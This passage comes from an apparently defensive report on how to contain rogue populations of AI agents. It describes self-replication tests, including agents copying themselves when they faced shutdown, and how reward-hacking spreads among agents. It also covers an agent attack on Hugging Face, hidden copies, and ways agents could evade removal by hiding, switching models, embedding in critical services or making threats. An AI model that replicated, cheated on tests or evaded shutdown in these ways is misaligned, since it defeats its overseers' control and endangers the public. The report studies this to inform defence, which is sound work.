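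The newest tests concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic and warn that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect such a population to double within days. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. The machines imitated Android devices and required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success.

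Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about self-replication in the eight-machine test. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. It copied a different model, with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news article on the study. The server's owner could have stopped the spread by shutting it down. The warning depends on a forecast that models small enough for such devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which Zhou and Freeman call a rough estimate.

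In most of these tests, researchers told the agents to replicate, so the results measure ability more than inclination. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. But Pan and colleagues reported cases in which an agent, while working on another task, learned that it faced shutdown and copied itself without explicit instructions.

### Drawing in other agents

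A rogue population can also gain members by influencing agents that already work for somebody else. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating on a test spreads in this way. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid assigned programming problems that each had one faulty test, which only code written to fool it could pass. The instructions forbade such code, and agents could report the fault instead.

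Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents cheated about as often whether or not the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat (53 of 84 with the message, 54 of 84 without).

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

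Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the other 191 rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

The planted cheater did not cause all of this. In the first of those rounds, 11% is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted cheater's code, so others must have started independently. Vaid found that merely watching honest teammates fail can lead some agents to cheat.

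Warnings from the honest agents kept the share of cheaters in the networks at 12%. In smaller teams, one warning about the faulty test cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Recruitment also depends on how long the cheating habit lasts, and these results are more reassuring. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So an agent recruited by example may stop being a member when its conversation ends, or even when its task changes.

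Cheating on a faulty test is also much less serious than joining a rogue population, because Vaid's agents were still doing the job they had been given. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the rush to join the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that agents can copy worse behavior too.

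### New launches by unwitting operators

In July, OpenAI unwittingly supplied the message board with new members whenever it launched another batch of agents. This kind of growth depends on the operator's plans, not on how many rogue agents already exist, so it adds a roughly steady number of members each day.

Suppose a company launches 5,000 agents a day for its own purposes, and 2% of them join a rogue population. Defenders who can remove 500 agents a day can easily keep up with the 100 who join. But even if they remove every rogue agent today, another 100 will join tomorrow, unless the company stops launching agents or eliminates whatever leads them to join.

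How much newcomers gain depends on what earlier agents left behind. In Vaid's experiments, notes passed on little of the willingness to cheat, but they can pass on skill very well. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the Anthropic study, troubleshooting notes from earlier generations raised later generations' success rate at setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

### A hypothetical race between copying and removal

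The numbers in this example are invented but plausible given the test results. An agent starts with ten copies, and each copy makes new ones at a steady rate. Defenders can remove 500 copies a day.

A population that doubles every *T* days grows at a rate of 0.693/*T* per day (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). The number of new copies per day is this rate multiplied by the population size. Removing 500 copies per day keeps up with growth as long as the population is smaller than 500 divided by the growth rate.

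If the population doubles every two days, the growth rate is 0.347 per day and the break-even size is about 1,440 copies. Ten copies reach that size in about 14 days, after a little over seven doublings. If the population doubles every six hours, the growth rate is 2.77 per day and the break-even size is about 180 copies, which ten copies reach in about 25 hours.

The slower rate is similar to the worm's average and to what Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices. The faster rate would require each agent to make one attempt an hour and succeed about 12% of the time. That success rate is within the range Air and colleagues measured, but an agent could keep it up only if it never ran out of easy targets. By comparison, a cartel recruiting at the rate in the Mexican model would take more than five years to double, even if it lost nobody.

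When the population is near the break-even size, a short delay decides whether defenders can eliminate it. In the two-day case, defenders who begin on day 14 face 1,280 copies and remove all of them in about six days. If they begin on day 15, they face about 1,810 copies, and ten days later there are more than 13,000.

Hiring more defenders gains little time. If they could remove 1,000 copies a day, the break-even size would double, but the population would reach it only two days later, after one more doubling. Slowing the growth helps much more. If the population doubled every four days, it would take about 33 days to start growing faster than the original defenders could remove copies. For the same reason, reducing recruitment works better than making more arrests in the cartel model.

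The fixed limit of 500 a day makes sense if people have to investigate each machine. If software does the work, the number removed may rise with the population. If defenders remove a fixed share of all copies each day, the share needed to stop growth doesn't depend on the population's size. A population that doubles every two days grows by 41% in one day, so defenders have to remove 29% of the enlarged total to return it to its starting size. If it doubles every six hours, it becomes 16 times as large in a day, and they have to remove 94%.

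A population's growth is limited by the number of computers available. A simple way to model this limit is to reduce the growth rate in proportion to the share of available computing power already in use. The population then adds the most copies per day at half its ceiling. If defenders can remove more than that number each day, they win no matter how late they start. With 500 removals a day, they can do this if the ceiling is below four times the original break-even size.

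| | Doubles every two days | Doubles every six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which growth outruns 500 removals a day | 1,440 | 180 |
| Time to reach it from ten copies | 14 days | 25 hours |
| Share to remove each day to prevent growth | 29% | 94% |
| Ceiling below which 500 a day always wins | 5,770 | 720 |

If more computing power is available, the population can grow faster than defenders remove copies, but it eventually levels off. With enough computing power for 10,000 copies and a population that doubles every two days, this happens once there are more than about 1,750 copies, and the population settles at about 8,250. The dropout term in the cartel model has the same mathematical form as this limit on growth. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues used it to calculate that if a single cartel recruits at 10% above the level where arrests would destroy it, arrests have to rise by 21% to compensate.

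The real ceiling is uncertain, and the number of copies may be a poor measure of what a population can do. In the Anthropic study, a 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 television boxes but produced only 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take about 43 minutes. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a network of two million such boxes, the size that the criminal botnet Kimwolf had reached, could run about 133,000 copies at once, but that together they would do only as much work as about 40 high-end H100 chips.

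### Copies that are not running

The example counts only running copies. A population can also leave copies in storage, which makes eradicating it much harder than removing running copies faster than they are replaced. Members of a human network who go into hiding need food and money, and over the years they may lose their commitment, confess or die. A stored copy costs almost nothing to keep and does not lose its commitment, so a population can hold thousands in reserve.

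A single surviving copy can rebuild the population. In the example, one copy that doubles every two days grows past the break-even size in 21 days, compared with 14 days for the original ten. If it doubles every six hours, it gets there in 45 hours. Reducing the population from thousands to one therefore gives defenders three weeks at best, unless they use the time to make copying harder.

Defenders are very unlikely to find every copy if there are many. Suppose a population has hidden 1,000 copies, and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They will miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

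A population that runs on an open-weight model does not have to hide the weights. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided by itself to download them from Hugging Face instead of copying its own. The population would then need to store only the harness and some instructions.

But a file on a disk does nothing until another agent, a scheduled program or a person runs it on a machine with enough computing power. By then, its passwords may have expired, and people may have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Such fixes offer only partial protection, since the worm in the 2026 study used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained. Still, a restarted population begins small, when removal works best, and defenders who kept records of the first outbreak will know what to look for.

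### Scarce hardware and shared weaknesses

An agent can copy itself easily only when it can reach a suitable machine. Air and colleagues' larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips, which few servers reachable over the internet have. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues are less confident of this, because organizations that own such chips routinely move large models around. Smaller models avoid much of the problem but are usually less capable, so a population faces a tradeoff between a few strong copies, which need scarce hardware, and many weak ones. Defenders can make this tradeoff harder by denying the agents computing power.

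Copies also share their weaknesses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) points out that a weakness in one model can be exploited in every agent that runs it, and found that 12 of 15 academic designs for AI trading systems used the GPT-4 family. The same would be true of a rogue population descended from one copy, so defenders who found an input that stops one copy could use it against all the others. In the example, defenders could then remove a fixed share of the population each day instead of at most 500 copies, and only removing a fixed share keeps up with exponential growth at any population size.

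It is uncertain how long the copies would stay alike. In Air and colleagues' tests, agents set up each new copy somewhat differently, which makes copies harder to recognize by their files. Agents might also change their models. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the security firm Irregular saw agents do this without being told to. However, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites evidence that errors are correlated across more than 350 language models, so mixing models might protect a population less than the number of models suggests.

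## Infiltrating the network and turning its members

Defenders who cannot remove members as fast as a network replaces them can try to get someone inside it instead. Police and intelligence services either send in their own person or persuade an existing member to work for them. They have used such people to learn what a network is planning, to lead members into mistakes, such as relying on phones that the police are monitoring, and to make members distrust each other. Fear of informers can create this distrust even where there are none.

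### Informers in the IRA

The Provisional IRA fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 to the 1990s, in a conflict that killed more than 3,500 people. The public learned of the IRA's best-known informers only after the fighting stopped. In 2003, several people who had taken part in the conflict alleged that a senior member of the IRA unit that hunted informers had himself been an informer, code-named Stakeknife. In 2005, Denis Donaldson, an official of the IRA's political wing, Sinn Féin, admitted to informing.

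Many writers then concluded that informers had helped force the IRA to make peace. In *British intelligence, the IRA and the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, Leahy (2020) disagrees, because the IRA was still mounting major attacks when the talks began. It bombed central Belfast between 1991 and 1993, fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991 and set off a large bomb in London's financial district in 1993. In Leahy's view, the war ended in a stalemate in which the IRA could keep fighting but could not win enough votes to get what it wanted.

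The IRA had also reorganized to resist informers. Leahy writes in *Did British intelligence force the IRA into peace?* that in the mid-1970s the group divided its units in Belfast and Derry into cells, typically of four to eight people. Small cells limit what an informer can learn and make the informer easier to find. Danny Morrison, once Sinn Féin's publicity director, explained that the more an informer gave away, the easier it was to identify "the common denominator".

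Leaders can quickly identify an informer who betrays many operations, even in a large group. Suppose that half of a group's members know about any given operation, and that its leaders keep track of who knew what. Each time the police stop an operation, the leaders can clear everyone who did not know about it. In a cell of eight with one informer, three betrayals leave an average of fewer than one innocent suspect. In a group of 1,000, it takes ten betrayals to reach that point.

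Rural units were harder to infiltrate. Their members came from small communities where everyone knew each other, and informers in Belfast had little access to them. The leadership kept apart from the rest of the organization and rarely took part in operations.

Leahy's critics think the informers did far more. The Broken Elbow's *An Observation On That Thesis About IRA Informers & The Peace Process* (2020) reports that by the early 1990s British intelligence believed one in three IRA members worked for it and that it was stopping 80% of IRA operations. Aaron Edwards argues in *Agents of Influence* (2021) that the intelligence war defeated the IRA, and a review published by the CIA (2021) largely accepts this. Edwards quotes Brendan Hughes, a former head of the IRA's internal security, who recalled "an awful sense of mistrust" by the late 1980s. In a review of Leahy's book, *The Intelligence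 War Against the IRA*, Mulroe finds Leahy persuasive about the countryside but less so about Belfast and Derry, and expects nobody will ever know how deeply the security forces had penetrated the IRA. In another review, Newbery complains that Leahy never properly weighs informers against other sources, such as surveillance.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Leahy himself reports claims from British and republican sources that intelligence prevented eight of every ten IRA attacks in Belfast. If so, informers saved many people from death or injury, but the remaining attacks were enough to keep the IRA in the negotiations. A retired police intelligence officer told the Dublin Review of Books that the aim was to make the organization incapable of acting, never to eradicate terrorism, and that two or three well-placed informers could do a lot to achieve this. Stopping 80% of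 attacks is good containment if each attack does limited damage, but it would be much less reassuring against AI agents that could cause a catastrophe with a single attack.

Keeping an informer in place can also do serious harm. In December 2025 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published the final report of Operation Kenova, a long investigation of the Stakeknife case. Investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports attributed to Stakeknife, who met his army handlers about once a week for more than a decade. The handlers paid him tens of thousands of pounds and told him that the whole intelligence world would feel his loss. They twice flew him away on holiday when they knew the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder. DW's *Britain's top IRA spy likely cost rather than saved lives* (2024) covers the interim report, which found that claims that he saved hundreds of lives were exaggerated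 and that the security forces had often failed to protect people they knew were in danger.

Acting on a secret can reveal who gave it away. In the late 1980s the army stopped passing Stakeknife's reports to the police for a time, because it suspected the police had used one in a way that might expose him. Handlers therefore have a reason to let some crimes go ahead. A company that planted an informer among rogue agents would have to decide, each time the informer reported an attack in progress, whether to stop the attack and risk exposing the informer.

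### AN0M, the phone network run by the FBI

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. One of the people building the next generation of such phones, who had a drug conviction and was facing new charges, agreed to build them for the FBI instead. According to SecurityWeek's *‘What’s the Price Today?’*, the FBI paid the builder $170,000 for a phone called AN0M, which sent a copy of every message to a server the FBI controlled.

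Criminals adopted AN0M because they trusted the people selling it. The builder's distributors had sold them earlier phones, and the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Ironside* explains that a buyer had to know a criminal to get one and that well-known crime figures vouched for the app. Although buyers vetted each other carefully, they had no good way to check the phone itself. The police also closed rival networks. RUSI's *Targeting Enablers of Transnational Crime* notes that this pushed crime groups toward AN0M, and that its active users rose from 3,000 to 9,000 after one rival, Sky Global, closed in March 2021.

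The operation had distributed more than 12,000 phones and collected 27 million messages by the time it ended in June 2021. The US Department of Justice's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* reports about 1,200 arrests and over 150 averted threats to life. Most of the benefit was intelligence, but the police got it by leading their opponents into a mistake. Traffickers who would normally have been careful openly discussed prices and smuggling routes and sent each other photographs of the drugs.

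Some gangs used AN0M to arrange shipments and another brand of phone to discuss money, so the FBI saw only part of their business. Exposure could also have ended the operation at any moment. In March 2021, an unknown blogger wrote that the phones were sending data to unidentified servers.

For AI agents, the equivalent of AN0M is a message board, file store or credential service that a defender secretly controls. In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally had something close to this, because the agents' message board was on the company's own systems. A defender who recognized such a board's value could read it and change what the agents saw there.

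### The FBI's campaign against the Ku Klux Klan

In September 1964 the FBI began a secret program called COINTELPRO-White Hate to disrupt the Klan and similar groups. *From White Supremacy to White Power* (Drabble, 2007) describes how the FBI escalated the program in 1966, mailing thousands of cartoons and hundreds of fake letters that portrayed Klan leaders as embezzlers. Some letters framed loyal leaders as informers, a tactic known as snitch-jacketing. The FBI's real informers stirred up quarrels and took over leadership posts, and by 1970 one of them was influencing the speeches of the head of the largest Klan organization.

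Klan membership fell from between 14,000 and 15,000 in 1967 to 4,300 in 1971, according to the FBI. Louisiana's Original Knights lost three-quarters of their members and split into three factions. Klansmen could not tell how many informers they had, and the FBI itself gave more than one figure. MuckRock's *FBI leadership claimed Bureau was “almost powerless” against KKK* describes Senate testimony in which a senior FBI official, James Adams, was asked about a figure of 2,000 informers, or one-fifth of the Klan's membership. Adams replied that the 2,000 covered all racial matters and that FBI informers made up only about 6% of the Klan's membership. He also said that the paranoia the FBI had induced had helped reduce Klan violence.

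Forged letters work best when they confirm something people already suspect. INDY Week cites the sociologist David Cunningham's finding that the FBI targeted existing suspicions that Klan leaders were exploiting the organization.

It is hard to say how much of the decline the program caused. Over the same years, southern juries began to convict Klansmen, Congress exposed the Klan's finances in public hearings, and the Klan lost its fight to preserve legal segregation. Membership kept falling after the program ended, to between 1,500 and 1,700 in 1974, which could reflect lasting distrust or just the defeat over segregation. The program's methods included an illegal burglary, and the FBI kept spreading propaganda even though violent confrontations followed, including at least one killing among Klansmen.

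Drabble argues that the campaign also helped turn a movement that had regarded the FBI as an ally into one that wanted to overthrow the federal government. Some Klansmen who left joined smaller groups with more violent aims. Louis Beam, whose essay made leaderless resistance famous, joined the largest Klan organization in Texas in 1968 and later blamed paid provocateurs for the collapse of the 1960s Klans. Infiltration had badly damaged a hierarchical organization, and some of its members responded by designing one that would be harder to infiltrate.

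### A turned member in a leaderless movement

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the Animal Liberation Front were close to Beam's model. They had no headquarters or membership lists, and anyone could commit sabotage in their name. Between 1996 and 2001 one group carried out 20 arsons in five western states, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center (2012). Its fire at the Vail ski resort in Colorado caused an estimated $12 million in damage, according to the FBI's *Eco-Terror Indictments* (2006).

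The Seattle Times' *An activist-turned-informant* (2006) describes how investigators sifted for years through the wreckage of more than a dozen major fires without finding enough evidence to charge anyone. Then one of the arsonists, Jacob Ferguson, began working for them in an investigation called Operation Backfire. He wore a recording device and captured 88 hours of conversation with his former partners. All ten co-conspirators he helped prosecute went to prison, according to Break All Chains' *An arsonist who testified against radical environmentalists is back in jail* (2011), which reposts a newspaper story. Ferguson had taken part in at least 14 arsons and acts of sabotage, more than any of the ten, but received probation.

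The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Know Your History*, written by an activist legal group with no sympathy for Ferguson, agrees that the case succeeded only because he cooperated. The movement was leaderless, but this did not protect the arsonists because their own group was much less so. They called themselves "the family", and the US Department of Justice described extensive joint planning. Each knew enough about the others to get them convicted. Ferguson could tell the FBI about the people he had worked with, but not about strangers who burned buildings under the same name.

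A turned AI agent could also expose agents it has never had contact with, because an investigator could use it to learn how to recognize other copies of the same model.

### Fake members in computer networks

Computer scientists have studied infiltration in networks where no central authority decides who may join. In a Sybil attack, a single opponent enters a network under many false identities and appears to be many independent members. The standard work on the problem, *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

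A member who meets a stranger online can test whether the stranger is real only by asking for something that takes resources to produce, such as the answer to a difficult computation. A party with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary member can therefore pass for a hundred members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can pass for even more by reusing the same machines. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because false members can vouch for each other. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later reviewed 90 papers on the problem and found that about half either proposed certification, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

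The number of false identities that a defender needs depends on their purpose. Suppose a population has 1,000 rogue agents, and each picks ten contacts at random from a public list of names. A defender who adds false names to the list gets these results:

| False names added | Real agents with at least one false contact | Real agents with only false contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | Almost none |
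| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly all | 39% |

Infiltrators can watch most of the population with a hundred false identities. They need many thousands to cut agents off from each other, because a single real contact can reconnect an agent to the others.

Researchers have infiltrated botnets, networks of hijacked computers that carry out an operator's orders. Machines in the Storm botnet found their orders by searching for keys that changed daily on a peer-to-peer network, in which computers communicate directly with each other. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (2008) describes how Thorsten Holz and colleagues worked out the keys, joined the network and watched it with false members. They also made the real orders hard to find by publishing large amounts of junk under the same keys, which worked because Storm's machines did not check who had published an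 order. Storm attracted so many outside investigators that it became difficult to tell which of its apparent members were infected.

Later botnets were better defended. Christian Rossow and colleagues examined the peer-to-peer botnets then active in *P2PWNED* (2013) and found that some contained over a million machines. By planting their own members in a botnet, investigators could find many infected computers that they could not contact from outside. But some botnets checked signatures on commands, so an infiltrator could not forge them. Machines in the Sality botnet also kept a score of how reliable each contact had been, which made it harder for newcomers to replace established contacts.

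These results only partly carry over to AI agents. The botnet programs followed fixed rules, so researchers who had worked out the rules knew how every machine would react. Rogue agents could notice that something was wrong and change their rules, and they could also misinterpret what they noticed.

### Getting a convincing member into a population of agents

Agents in a leaderless population would find it hard to keep infiltrators out. Anyone can invent a name, and an instance has no long-time acquaintances who can confirm who it is. The signatures that agents adopted in July could show that two messages came from the same author, but not whose side that author was on. A human infiltrator may need years to become trusted, but in July agents took assignments from a newcomer on its first day.

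A company that holds the population's weights can also start an instance that writes and reasons like the real members. If the agents try to recognize each other by how they answer unusual questions, this instance should pass. The company can test a false report before sending it, which police could not do with the letters they forged to Klansmen. It can set up copies in a sealed environment, give them the messages the rogue agents have been reading, and see how they respond to the report.

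The rehearsal is only as good as the defender's knowledge of what the real agents have seen. Agents with different notes may react differently, and a copy that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually.

Using the same model also creates a loyalty problem. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading about it on the board, and there is no obvious reason why a copy the company sent to spy on such a group wouldn't do the same. Even the AI that analyzed the records for METR's investigators tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A different model might be more loyal but less convincing. The company could reduce the risk by limiting the infiltrator to observing and having a separate model or a person decide what it posts.

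Members can also protect themselves after an infiltrator has joined by keeping each plan within a small cell and recording who knew about it. If plans are betrayed, they can use the IRA's method and look for a member who knew about all of them. Software can keep these records perfectly and check them in seconds. However, the method assumes that one informer keeps reporting. A defender with hundreds of false identities can have each one betray a single operation and then disappear, so that no one member is linked to all the betrayals.

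Criminal gangs sometimes test newcomers by asking them to commit a crime that a police officer would refuse to commit. Rogue agents could do the same by requiring each newcomer to break into a real system. A company could not lawfully let its infiltrator comply, and the Stakeknife case shows how dangerous it can be for handlers to tolerate an informer's crimes. The company might be able to stage a convincing victim, but the agents could then ask for proof that outsiders had suffered real damage.

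False information should work better when agents cannot test it. They can quickly discard a password that does not work, but in July, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist, though nobody had planted the idea. A defender who wanted to waste a population's time would probably do better with a plausible story about something hidden than with false technical advice. But the mistaken belief about the grader also led the agents to attack Hugging Face, so misleading agents without knowing what they will do next could make them more harmful.

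Destroying trust may be harder among agents than it was in the Klan. The forged letters exploited members' resentment about money and status, and agents with similar aims may have little reason to fight over either. But they still need to know whose reports to rely on. If a tenth of the reports on a board are false and look like the rest, members have to check them all or accept some bad ones. Checking uses resources they could have put into an attack, even if no agent feels betrayed.

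### How many hostile members a group can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, 1982) gives an exact answer to one version of this question. If members of a group cannot sign their messages, the loyal members can be certain of agreeing on a plan only when traitors make up less than a third of the group.

The smallest case shows why. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have to agree on whether to attack or retreat, and one of them is a traitor. Ann tells Bob to attack, but Carol tells Bob that Ann ordered her to retreat. Either Ann is the traitor and gave them different orders, or Carol is the traitor and is lying about what Ann said. Bob receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which of them is the traitor.

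By this rule, a population of 1,000 loyal agents loses its guarantee of agreement once a defender adds 500 false members, who then make up exactly a third of the total. A company can start more than 500 agents in minutes. If members sign their messages, however, Carol can no longer misreport what Ann said, and the loyal members can agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they can reach each other reliably.

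Agreement is a narrow test, however, because a member can sign every message honestly and still hand in bad work. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues studied this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) by making some agents in small teams introduce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others who could also talk to each other, by 10.5% in teams arranged as a chain, and by 23.7% in teams of equals. *NetSafe* (2025), by Miao Yu and colleagues, found that false and harmful information spread more easily through densely connected networks of agents.

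These teams were small, ran on older models and were not hiding from anyone. If the pattern holds for larger groups, a coordinator that checks other agents' work protects the group from infiltrators. Stopping the coordinators might then do little on its own, but it could make infiltrators more effective. An open board like the one in July would be especially vulnerable to them, because a single false report reaches everyone.

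Planted members can be useful without lying. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, planted agents that warned their teammates about a faulty test prevented most of the cheating if nobody had yet accepted a cheat. A defender could similarly plant agents that tell others an attack is outside their task and explain how to report it. This would be easier to justify than forging letters, and it would not teach the real members to distrust every warning.

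### What could make an instance defect

People become informers because of threats, money or disillusion. Ferguson avoided prison, as the builder of AN0M presumably hoped to, and Stakeknife received money and flattery. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who helped take oil ministers hostage in Vienna in 1975, was tired of life underground and came to see his comrades' beliefs as callous. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) uses Klein as an example of someone who left after weighing the personal drawbacks of terrorism.

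An AI instance may want something that a company can provide, even though it has no prison sentence to avoid and no use for a house. The July agents wanted a passing score, which OpenAI could have given them at no loss to itself. Some models may also want to stay in operation.

Disillusion may be the most promising of the three motives. Many of the July agents had doubts about the attack, but the few that considered warning a human saw no way to do it or thought it was not their job. A company could address both problems by giving every agent a simple way to report misconduct and telling it that reporting is part of its work. Doing so might have produced an informer among the July agents on the first day, without bribes or threats.

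A defender can also learn which offers work by trying several on the same instance from the same starting point. A detective who makes a suspect a clumsy offer may not get a second chance, but a company that has saved an instance's files and working memory can restart it from that point and try a different offer. Since copies tend to reason alike, an offer that one accepts or refuses could get the same response from many others in the same position.

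The main difficulty is that defection does not necessarily reduce the number of rogue agents. When Ferguson changed sides, the arsonists had one fewer member. An AI instance, however, can accept an offer, cooperate fully and leave behind a copy of itself that has no record of the deal. Its cooperation is still useful for what it reveals about the others, but a company cannot tell how many remain by counting the instances that return.

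### Offering terms

Some people would go further and negotiate with a whole population. They argue that hunting down every copy would probably fail, and that the agents may not be deeply hostile, because those that escaped to score well on a task are pursuing a goal that people trained them to pursue. Treating them as enemies could also make later conflicts worse by teaching other AI systems to expect no mercy. Negotiators would open a channel, ask for a representative and find out what the agents want. They would explain that the agents had committed crimes and frightened people, and ask them to return voluntarily. In exchange, the company would promise not to delete them, and might let them finish some tasks for full marks or give them their own sandbox.

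The historical record gives this idea some support. Jones and Libicki examined 648 terrorist groups that were active between 1968 and 2006. They set aside groups that were still active and those that had splintered, whose members usually continued fighting under another name. That left 268, and they judged the main reason that each had ended:

| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
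|---|---|
| Joined the political process or gave up violence | 43% |
| Police and intelligence work | 40% |
| Achieved its goals | 10% |
| Military force | 7% |

Groups with narrow goals were more likely to settle, because a government can change a policy more easily than it can agree to a revolution. Most of the July agents were only trying to pass a test, which by that standard made them ideal candidates for a deal. A population that had come to pursue its own growth would be much harder to satisfy.

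The figures do not show that negotiation works better than policing, because Jones and Libicki assigned each group one main cause for its ending, although they acknowledge that police pressure can make a political solution more attractive. Italy combined negotiation and policing by offering shorter sentences to terrorists who gave information that helped dismantle their groups, and 389 had accepted by 1989. The political category also includes groups that stopped without any agreement, such as a French group that briefly used terrorism to protest the 2001 war in Afghanistan. The study offers little evidence about leaderless networks because it defines a terrorist group as having some command structure.

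The lack of a leader is a serious obstacle to a deal. The British government could negotiate with the IRA because its leaders could call a ceasefire and expect most members to obey. A representative of a population of agents could describe what the others want but could not commit them to a deal. Copies that reason alike might all accept the same public offer without a leader, an advantage no human movement has had, unless their experiences had led them to different aims.

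Critics also object that generous terms would reward bad behavior. If only dangerous agents get an offer, agents have a reason to become dangerous first, for instance by threatening to release a biological weapon. An agent could also attempt a takeover, expecting to survive if it failed, and ask for terms afterward. Supporters reply that people often gain more from bargaining than they lose to extortion, and that the July agents showed some restraint, as when one vetoed an email that would have deceived a researcher. A company could remove much of the problem by offering safe return before any attack and giving agents without leverage the same terms. It could also withdraw the offer from any agent that makes a threat.

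Negotiation may be impossible with some populations. Criminals could release agents running on an open-weight model whose safeguards they had removed, and the copies least willing to give up might survive longest. Such a population would have no original developer to return to, and nobody could make it an offer on behalf of everyone it might target.

### A credible threat of shutdown

Defenders can also influence agents by making sure they expect to be stopped if they do serious harm. Hiding indefinitely is difficult. If a population has a 1% chance of discovery each hour, and the hours are independent, defenders have a 38% chance of finding it within two days and a 99.9% chance within a month. Agents that plan to last longer than that have to consider what defenders will do after finding them.

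The agents could respond by behaving well enough that nobody wants to shut them down. They could also try to make shutdown harmful, for example by running inside a service that a hospital needs. Defenders can make the second strategy less attractive by ensuring in advance that they can switch systems off easily at any time, and that the people who depend on those systems can tolerate the interruption.

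The threat of shutdown can improve agents' behavior only if defenders treat harmful and harmless agents differently. Let *d* be the chance that defenders find an agent, *m* the chance that they shut it down if they find it doing harm, and *r* the chance that they shut it down if they find it behaving harmlessly. Doing harm then raises the agent's risk of shutdown by *d*(*m* − *r*). If *d* is 38%, *m* is 100% and *r* is 20%, the added risk is about 30 percentage points. If defenders shut down every rogue agent they find, *r* is also 100% and the added risk is zero, so the threat gives agents a reason to hide but no reason to be harmless.

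The formula shows that a threat works better alongside an offer, because an agent that can return safely has more to lose by doing harm. It also shows a weakness of threats, which is that an agent can reduce *d* by hiding better, and a frightening threat gives it more reason to try. Price and Johnston found no such problem in their data on terrorist and insurgent leaders, but those leaders, unlike AI agents, could not store themselves on a disk and wait.

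A threat against a single instance may also have little effect on a population. If an agent cares more about its goal than about its own survival, and other copies will carry on the work, losing one instance hardly matters to it. Several of the July agents accepted the end of their own runs to help the group. A threat to shut down the whole population would be more effective, but defenders could carry it out only against agents they can reach, such as those that depend on one company's model.

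## Cutting communication between members

Defenders who cannot reach a network's members may still be able to close the channel those members use to communicate. Governments have switched off phone networks, technology companies have deleted accounts, and police have seized servers. But a channel can also be useful to defenders, so closing it does not always help them.

### Phones in Iraq and Africa

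During the Iraq war, insurgents acted as if mobile phones helped them. They attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up towers. The Taliban in Afghanistan instead ordered companies to switch off towers at night, and destroyed some, to stop villagers from calling in tips.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied how mobile coverage affected insurgent violence in Iraq, where less than 10% of the population had coverage at the start of 2004. They compared the dates on which 2,416 towers began operating with records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks through early 2009. They found no consistent sign that the month in which a tower opened depended on violence. It depended largely on slow officials and disputes over land ownership. This matters because phones would have looked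 safer than they were if companies had avoided violent places.

In the strictest version of the researchers' test, about two extra towers in a district led to 10% fewer attacks the next month, an effect that faded after about two months. They also compared towers that brought coverage to new places with towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. New coverage reduced attacks over the next four months by about 40% of their average level. Roadside bombings fell most clearly, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set off bombs.

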